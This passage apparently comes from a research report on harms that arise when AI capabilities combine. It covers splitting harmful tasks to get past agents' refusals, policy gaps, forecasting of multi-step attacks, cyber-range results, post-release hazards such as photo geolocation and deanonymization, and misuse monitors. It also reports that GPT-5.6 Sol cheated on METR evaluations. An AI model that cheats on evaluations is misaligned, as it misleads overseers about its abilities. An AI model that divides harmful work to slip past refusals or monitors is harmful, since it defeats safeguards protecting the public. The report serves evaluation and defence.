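The researchers tested seven agents. Six gave similar results, while the seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had weaker refusal training:

| Agents and measure | Whole task | Divided task |
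|---|---|---|
| Six agents: refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Six agents: fully succeeded | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: fully succeeded | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of these agents each completed at least two fifths of the tasks in divided form. A developer that tested the same tasks only as whole requests would have concluded that these agents were reasonably safe. When they failed at a divided task, they had usually made a mistake in carrying it out rather than refused.

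Dividing a task hides its purpose, but it also supplies a plan and makes each step easier. When given whole tasks, Qwen refused 23.8% and completed about 21% of the rest. If dividing the tasks had only prevented refusals, and the refused tasks were about as difficult as the others, its success rate would have risen to about 21%. It rose to 32%, so easier steps probably account for most of the gain. How much each effect contributed is unknown for the other six agents, because the researchers didn't test versions without refusal training.

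Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model tested with its refusals removed, refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them. An attacker with only that model would have failed, so the capable agents' contribution was important even though they usually refused the whole request.

More capable agents weren't always more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, based on their reading of the agents' records. They ran the largest models only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a test of a developer's best model may not cover its smaller ones.

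Automatic checks of the simulated workplace decided about three quarters of the scoring criteria, so the results depend less on an AI judge than those of the flawed-code experiment. However, the tasks are mostly office crimes, and nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime. A real attacker would also need access to a company's systems. The benchmark is strong evidence that refusal tests should include divided tasks, but it doesn't measure the risk of the same approach in biology.

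### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act began in August 2026.

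Two of the code's rules address weaknesses of end-to-end tests. Developers must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". Such testing could reveal harms that nobody had imagined. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, but the code doesn't specify its size.

Tests must also reflect how people will use the model. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers' tests to match the tools and surrounding software they plan to connect to the model. Developers must also consider what companies already use with similar models. The chapter lists access to tools, including other AI models, and interactions between AI systems as possible sources of risk, but it leaves developers to decide which combinations to test.

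The chapter suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, including their design and analysis. At DecompBench's speed, one computer running continuously for those four weeks could test roughly every pair of 100 skills once.

Developers must update their risk assessment if new tools, more computing time or new uses materially change what a model can do or how people use it. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

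The six-month rule lets a developer skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. But another company's release can make an unchanged model more dangerous, as Llama 2 70B did for Claude 3 Opus. A separate rule requires an update whenever developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. That could cover such a release, but only if the developer notices it and recognises its importance.

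### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, defines its weapons thresholds by outcomes. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do everything from design to deployment without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. This threshold covers the model and the people together, so separate tests of knowledge or planning wouldn't be enough to show whether a model meets it.

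Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The new version of its policy also drops the May 2025 version's separate sections on preliminary assessment, comprehensive assessment and the decision about a model's capabilities.

Anthropic promises to report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A new tool or a rival's model doesn't by itself trigger the extra analysis, so a dangerous combination involving either might not be analysed until the next regular report.

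According to ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version treats any one-time attempt to elicit a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework combines frequent evaluations that need few resources with rarer, more rigorous ones. Long-range autonomy, which an agent needs to combine many steps without help, is only a "research category". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses this label for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for regular tracking. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version.

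Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to describing combinations directly, because it defines its critical levels as minimal sets of capabilities. Each time a model passes a safety assessment, a developer using this definition could record which capabilities in the set the model lacks. If a new tool or another company's model later supplies the missing capabilities, the developer would know which assessment to repeat.

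## Forecasting when the parts will work together

A developer who has recorded which capabilities a model lacks will also want to know when a later model will have all of them working together. This is hard to judge from scores on separate skills, because the success rate on a long task is the product of the success rates on its steps. Models can improve steadily at each step but keep failing the whole task for a long time, then start to succeed within a few releases.

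### A 20-step task

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p^20. This is about 12% when p is 90%, 36% when p is 95% and 82% when p is 99%. An improvement from 90% to 99% on each step is a gain of only nine percentage points, but it raises the success rate on the whole task by about 70 points.

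The next table assumes that the failure rate per step halves with each new generation of models:

| Generation | Failure rate per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

The same arithmetic gives the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as:

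H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here s is the success rate required for the whole task. When s is 50%, H is about 7 steps if p is 90%, 14 if p is 95%, 69 if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly.

### Retries, linked failures and bottlenecks

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent can often try again. If it notices every failed step and repeats it once, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99%. An agent that notices only half of its mistakes gains much less. Someone with time to spare can also restart the whole task.

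| Success per step | No second chance | Half of failed steps repeated once | All failed steps repeated once | At least one success in five full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% | 48% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% | 89% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A forecast that ignores retries will therefore place the rapid rise too late. In this example, a program that reliably checked the agent's work would raise success from 12% to 82% without any improvement in the model. The benefit is smaller if a mistake can't be undone, as when a failed login locks an account.

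Steps can also fail together. Suppose a model averages 90% per step because it gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth. It then completes 90% of tasks, rather than the 12% expected if each task had 20 steps that failed independently. If its average rises to 95% and then 99% in the same way, its success on whole tasks rises equally, without a sudden jump. Retrying wouldn't help, because the model would fail the same tasks every time.

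In other cases, one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting the first 15 totals all correct. A model with a constant 99% success rate on each word would have taken 69 words to fall below 50%.

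When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. Of these reasoning models, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. To complete a 2,100-step task half of the time, a model would need to get about 99.97% of steps right, compared with about 99.84% for a 432-step task. Both models would probably get a perfect score on a test of 100 single steps.

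A bottleneck changes the forecast most. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at 19 of a task's 20 steps but only 2% of the time at the other. Its average is 94%, from which the formula would predict success on 30% of whole tasks. The actual rate is below 2%, and perfecting the 19 easier steps would raise it only to 2%. If a later model does the hard step 90% of the time, success on the whole task jumps to 74%, although the average per step rises only to about 99%. The same jump could happen without a better model if a person or a second model can do the hard step.

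### Are the jumps artefacts of scoring?

Researchers have argued over similar jumps in the abilities of single models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were an artefact of how researchers scored the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump, while the probability a model assigns to the correct words rises smoothly.

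In the 20-step task, likewise, success on the whole task jumps while success on each step rises steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a test reports only whether a model's underlying score exceeds a pass mark. If the score rises slowly past the mark, the reported result still changes abruptly from fail to pass.

Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large collections of exam questions using the probability models gave each answer. These smoother scores still improved markedly only after a model's average prediction error in training fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other jumps that remain, including some in arithmetic and translation. It also objects that the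 2023 paper's test for a jump was too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as a jump.

Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. Even when it explains a jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that corresponds to harm. A fraud that fails at the last step moves no money. Other harms can be partial. For example, an intruder who gets halfway through a network may still steal some files. A smooth score is more useful for predicting when a model will succeed, but the result on the whole task shows whether it can cause the harm.

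### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord tested whether the arithmetic of chained steps fits real agents. METR measures how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human time, at which an AI agent succeeds half of the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon, and by early 2025 it had been doubling about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person:

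success rate = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts like a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Comparing the fits by eye, Ord found that this one-parameter curve matched METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, and called for a formal statistical test. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, the model also implies that AI systems will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%.

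Later evidence counts against a single constant rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put its 80% time horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones, whereas Ord's model predicts about a third. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls over the course of a task. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. The two versions give quite different forecasts away from the 50% point:

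| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% time horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% |

The last row matters most for misuse. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once at the lower rate, but only about 16 at the higher one.

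However, Hamilton's result doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its overall success rate is 50%. On two-hour tasks of the same two kinds, its success rates are 81% and 1%, an average of 41%. The average falls more slowly than Ord's formula predicts, but only because some tasks are easier than others. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like Hamilton's can't rule out this explanation, however accurate the data.

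Zhao's alternative uses repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout the task, it is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a comparable two-hour task. In this example, both probabilities are 41%. If the failure rate fell during the task, two successes in a row would be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long.

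In METR's records, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. An older set of results suggested a rising rate for five leading models. In a newer set, no leading model showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test assumes that attempts are independent and that longer tasks resemble extended versions of shorter ones. A rising rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that difficulty grows faster with task length for AI than for people.

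Ord's model is therefore a useful rough guide near the 50% point but a poor basis for forecasts far from it. It is unclear from the data which curve should replace it, since Hamilton's curve fitted seven AI models better and METR's fitted seven others better. Ord notes that one of these curves predicts a 99% time horizon 20 times shorter than the other.

Measurements are also less certain for newer models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

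### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on both individual cyber security skills and complete attacks, so its results show how well one predicts the other. The Last Ones, a simulated network, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

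The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI gave the model access to the network and had deliberately built a route through it. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

Partial scores gave some warning. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished the attack but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. If a model were equally likely to get stuck at every step, that average would imply complete success in about 22% of attempts. A tester who counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero and missed this sign that a somewhat better model would succeed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a success rate of about 46% by the same calculation, but it actually succeeded in 30% of attempts. Both models finished less often than predicted, possibly because a few steps were much harder than the rest,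 but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

Scores on single-skill tests also rose before the first complete attack, but they predicted it less precisely. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI considers the result on The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has few networks to test models on. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

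A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones.

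AISI's forecasts of timing quickly went out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection too. Under Ord's model, doubling that length means roughly halving the failure rate per step. Success on the 20-step task would then rise from 1% to 60% in two years at the November rate, or in 14 months at the February rate.

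AISI next built Zero Energy, a harder network than the earlier ones, with automated security controls and no planted route. It took five months to build and secure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results that AISI published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed; an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

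AISI switched off the models' safeguards and gave them no internet access. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold, but the models had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The results therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection on a live network, or how well they would do if they had to break in from outside.

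Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so there were no earlier partial scores on that network to forecast from. Models went from no successes to succeeding on every completed attempt. This looks more like the removal of a bottleneck than a steady fall in random mistakes, which would normally produce some intermediate results. But AISI tested only three models, so it could easily have missed an intermediate stage. One possible bottleneck is the ability to do original research. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

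Tests with many targets show a more gradual change. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. A single network can go from unsolved to solved in one release, so a set of networks of graded difficulty would give forecasters more partial results.

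### Known and unknown combinations

Component scores are most useful when forecasters already know how an attack would work. They can then measure each step, watch the weakest one and allow for retries. AISI could do much of this with The Last Ones because it had designed the 32 steps. Even so, such a forecast may be wrong by many months, as AISI's changing estimates show.

Nobody had a list of steps to measure for Zero Energy, because AISI had not planted a route. Forecasters could still expect better models to get in eventually, since AISI had chosen the harmful outcome and could test for it from end to end. If nobody has thought of the outcome either, high scores in coding, planning and persuasion don't show which combination of these skills would be dangerous. In Spera's terms, forecasters can use the arithmetic to help estimate when a model will be able to carry out a known rule, but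 not to find rules missing from the list.

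## Hazards found only after release

When a dangerous combination is missing from every list, people may discover it only by using a released model. Such discoveries are easy to claim in hindsight, because almost any misuse of a general-purpose model involves several skills. A case belongs to this class only if it meets three conditions:

- The developer knew of the separate skills and judged them acceptable.
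- The developer did not test the combination before release.
- Someone documented the hazard after release.

The hardest thing to establish is that a developer didn't test the combination. Developers publish only some of their results, so they may have run a test that doesn't appear in a model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release).

### Finding where someone took a photograph

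OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that, in testing, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images could usually narrow a photo's location only to the city. OpenAI concluded that this made people less likely to find someone's precise location "via the model alone".

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model could crop an image to inspect a detail and then search the web, all while reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) described tests of two image-related risks, identifying a person and making unfounded claims about one. o3 refused to identify people in every ordinary test and in 95% of those designed to trick it. Neither risk covers a stalker who already knows who is in a photo and wants to know where they live. Outside testers also looked for weaknesses in how o3 handled images, but the card gives only overall ratings of their results.

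Users discovered within the month that o3 could work out where a photo was taken. According to heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, o3 examined parts of an image more closely than earlier models did and used the details in web searches. OpenAI's announcement of the new image features had not mentioned this ability. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes the company's reply to questions about privacy, which listed identifying locations in emergencies among the benefits. The reply shows that OpenAI knew about the ability by then, but not whether it had tested for it before release.

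In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models could work out where a photo was taken. They used 500 of their own photos from California, many taken in or around homes, and counted how often a single guess fell within 564 metres of the right place, which California's privacy law treats as a precise location. For comparison, they recruited 268 people who had little experience of the task and could search the internet.

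| Who guessed | Gave a usable answer | Within 564 metres, all photos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | 88.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% |

o3 did more than twice as well as the people. But GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, came within a point of o3, and the settings that Luo and colleagues list for o3 don't mention web search. The ability may therefore owe more to better image analysis and wider knowledge than to the combination that users noticed. If so, OpenAI could have caught it by repeating its 2023 test on the new models. Running o3 on the same photos with and without search would show how much the combination added.

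Later models are cheap and accurate. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world and removed famous landmarks and other direct clues. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre, for about 17 cents each. In *GeoAgent* (2026), a test in which models explore a location before they guess, the same model had a median error of 5 km, against 996 km for the human reference. The photos and scoring differ too much between these studies to measure how fast models improved.

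People could work out locations from photos before AI. In 2019 a stalker reportedly found a Japanese singer's home with the help of a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. The studies measure how much easier such a search has become and don't count victims. On the published record, the o3 case probably meets all three conditions, but it is weak evidence about composition because a test of one skill alone might have revealed the hazard.

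### Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

People who post under a pseudonym often mention their job, city or hobbies. As with Sweeney's hospital records, these details can identify someone when combined, even if no single one does. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from such details in ordinary text.

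In one test, an agent with web access tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 251 people and was right about 226 of them, which is 67% of all the users (its recall) and 90% of those it named (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

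Larger tests matched accounts against a fixed pool of candidates and compared language models with an older statistical method. At 99% precision, recall was:

| What the researchers matched | Candidate accounts | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| One person's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
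| One person's earlier and later Reddit posts | 10,000 | close to 0% | about 33% |

The film result is low largely because most people had mentioned few films in both places. At 90% precision, the models found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may be unusually easy to find. People who link their accounts in public may care little about anonymity, and two halves of one person's history are likely to be more alike than two accounts the person keeps separate. The researchers also tried their agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged 9 of those names correct but couldn't fully verify them.

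Every account in the table had a match among the candidates, so the precision is higher than it would be in many real searches. Suppose a method correctly identifies 45% of the accounts that have a match and names the wrong person for 0.5% of all accounts. If every account has a match, about 99% of the names it gives are right. If only one account in a hundred has a match, about 47% are right, because 10,000 accounts produce 45 right names and 50 wrong ones.

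The researchers estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their approach would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision. To do that, it could make no more than about one false identification per million accounts. They tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, and even no errors in that sample would be consistent with as many as 600 per million. The study provides good evidence that models can link many accounts when a match is likely, but it can't support such a precise claim about cases where matches are rare.

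Lermen and colleagues think that better refusal training might help a little. They doubt that providers can detect and block such attacks, because the separate requests resemble ordinary work such as summarising a text. Claude 3 Opus faced the same difficulty in the flawed-code experiment.

The case clearly meets two of the conditions, since the skills were familiar and accepted, and the researchers documented the hazard using models already on the market. It is unclear whether any developer had tested for it. One test used models from Google, xAI and OpenAI together, and a company that tested only its own products would have missed that combination. Developers could have foreseen the danger, because researchers had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews long before. But the conditions concern whether a developer tested the combination, and a company can foresee a danger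 without testing for it.

### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and is designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* lists it among the designs that survived 18 months of evaluation for a possible US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. One researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, occasionally guided the model. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

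For HAWK-256, a small practice version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program can recover a key for this version in under four hours on a large server. The estimate for HAWK-512, one of the versions proposed for real use, fell from 2^150 steps to 2^108, which is still far too many for anyone to carry out. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day because the changes needed to restore its security would have made it uncompetitive.

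Much of the attack already existed. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but had not found one that worked against HAWK. Mythos Preview found one. In Spera's terms, specialists had published the rule, and the model supplied the missing precondition. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. A person reached similar results later that week, though knowing an attack existed may have helped.

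This case does not meet the conditions because Anthropic had not released the model to the public. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written the day after the announcement, calls it unreleased. Selected partners had access, but Anthropic had restricted access because of the model's cyber abilities. Even if partner access counts as release, Anthropic had therefore not judged those abilities acceptable for general use. The attack also endangered no one, because nobody was using HAWK.

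The HAWK attack is still useful evidence of how late a developer can discover what its own model can do. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely in February. The cyber tests Anthropic published in April covered finding and exploiting flaws in software, but not in the mathematical design of codes. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June.

### Other candidates

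Mythos Preview's ability to attack software more clearly fails to meet the conditions, because Anthropic found it before any release. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude probably doesn't meet them either, because developers were already testing models on multi-step network attacks by then.

The prompt injection flaws that Willison listed in 14 products come closer to being hazards found only after release. The three permissions involved are all ordinary features, and researchers reported the danger after companies had combined them in a product. The companies fixed the flaws promptly, which suggests that they had not knowingly accepted them, but their private test results could show otherwise.

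These examples can't show how common such hazards are. People may never notice some of them, and a company that finds one before release may fix it without telling anyone.

### Why discovery comes late

A model can become more capable after release without any change to its parameters. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that people add to a trained model, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolding. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

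Users could therefore get abilities from an existing model that its developer expected only from a much larger one. The estimates came from published benchmarks, and different techniques helped with different tasks, so a developer can't apply the fivefold figure to a particular hazard.

Later results show similar gains on tasks closer to harm. When Lermen and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1% on the Hacker News accounts, and from 1.4% to 2.8% on the film forums. In the study by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o at first gave a usable answer for 13% of photos. With a different prompting method, it answered 74% of those it had left unanswered, and placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres of where they were taken.

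Testers can mistake reluctance or an unfinished attempt for inability. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points across one set of locations because it often gave no answer. When it did answer, it averaged 4,324, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which answered every time.

Mythos Preview initially responded that nobody could improve on the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. An Anthropic researcher then sent a few messages encouraging it to look for new ideas, without giving technical help. The model went on to make the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, although the attack remains impractical. A tester who accepted the first reply would have recorded that the model couldn't do this.

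The number of agents can also matter. In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, while another pursued it and found that it worked. A test with a single agent might have ended when the agent rejected the idea.

New product features give a model more to combine. When Willison tried o3 on a photo taken near home, it used details from earlier conversations until Willison switched off ChatGPT's memory. Memory spoiled that test, but in normal use it gives the model more clues. A developer who starts every test with an empty history will miss this. A companion model released later can have a similar effect.

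Falling costs can create a hazard even when a model does nothing that a skilled person couldn't. Lermen and colleagues argue that their agents rely on the same clues a human investigator would use, but need minutes instead of hours. At 17 cents per photo, someone could try to find where 10,000 photos were taken for about $1,700. A pre-release test that measures only whether a model outperforms experts would not detect the drop in cost.

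Finally, users try far more things than testers can. Suppose a hazard appears in one conversation in a million. A company that runs 10,000 varied test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. After release, users having ten million conversations a day would see it about ten times daily. Giving a smaller group early access helps. For example, OpenAI gave more than 1,000 people access to GPT-4's image features for three months before their wider release. If each person had ten conversations, the group would still have had only about a 1% chance of finding this hazard.

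### Changing or withdrawing a model

A company that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it once someone documents a hazard. OpenAI now labels o3's system card as describing a system no longer in production. An earlier change of models affected people who locate photos for legitimate reasons, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models that the investigative group Bellingcat had found best at locating photos. On one test photo of a Dutch beach, two versions of GPT-5 did worse than their predecessors and chose a beach in France.

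That change reduced an ability that people could misuse, though nothing in the account suggests OpenAI made it for safety. It also took a useful tool away from investigators and gave the public little protection, because Google's AI Mode identified the beach correctly.

A developer can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. Llama 4 Maverick identified where photos were taken about as well as the non-experts did, so it added little accuracy, but people who have downloaded it can still connect it to better tools. If someone finds a more effective way to use such a model, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch.

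Photos and posts are also hard to withdraw once other people have copied them. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes small, revealing details in a photo before its owner posts it. The tool cut the proportion of photos that Gemini 3 Flash could locate to within a kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%. It can't protect copies that strangers have already saved, and a better model may find clues in those copies that today's models miss.

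## Detecting and limiting harmful combinations in use

Besides withdrawing the model, a company that discovers a dangerous combination after release can look for people using the combination and limit what they can access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) shows why single requests are a poor basis for identifying these people. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair the code or attack it, and the request can be identical in both cases.

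### From single requests to users and installed sets

Companies watch for misuse with monitors, programs that read a model's traffic and flag or block suspicious activity. A monitor can judge a whole session, one user's activity across many sessions, or related activity from several accounts, rather than one request at a time. For an agent with add-ons, it makes sense to assess all the add-ons together, because the danger comes from the permissions the agent holds at the same time.

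A monitor has more evidence when it examines more than a single request. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account may have made hundreds of requests, and that an analyst can sometimes link the account to an attack that has already happened.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that each known harm requires. After every session, the monitor records which of these components the model supplied, and it flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any one harm. This is close to checking a pool of capabilities against Spera's list of minimal unsafe sets, and it has the same weakness, because the monitor can't flag a harm that nobody has listed. It could also flag innocent users, such as a web developer who has good reasons to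 collect both a login page and code that sends emails.

Isak and Dressman also measured how dividing a harmful task affects its success rate. They gave nine models two harmful tasks in one request, over several turns of a conversation, and across separate sessions. The average success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4%, respectively, but dividing the tasks made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

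### The Pennsylvania benchmark

To test monitors fairly, researchers need harmful tasks that models refuse when asked directly. The WMDP questions that Glukhov and colleagues used don't meet this condition. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them.

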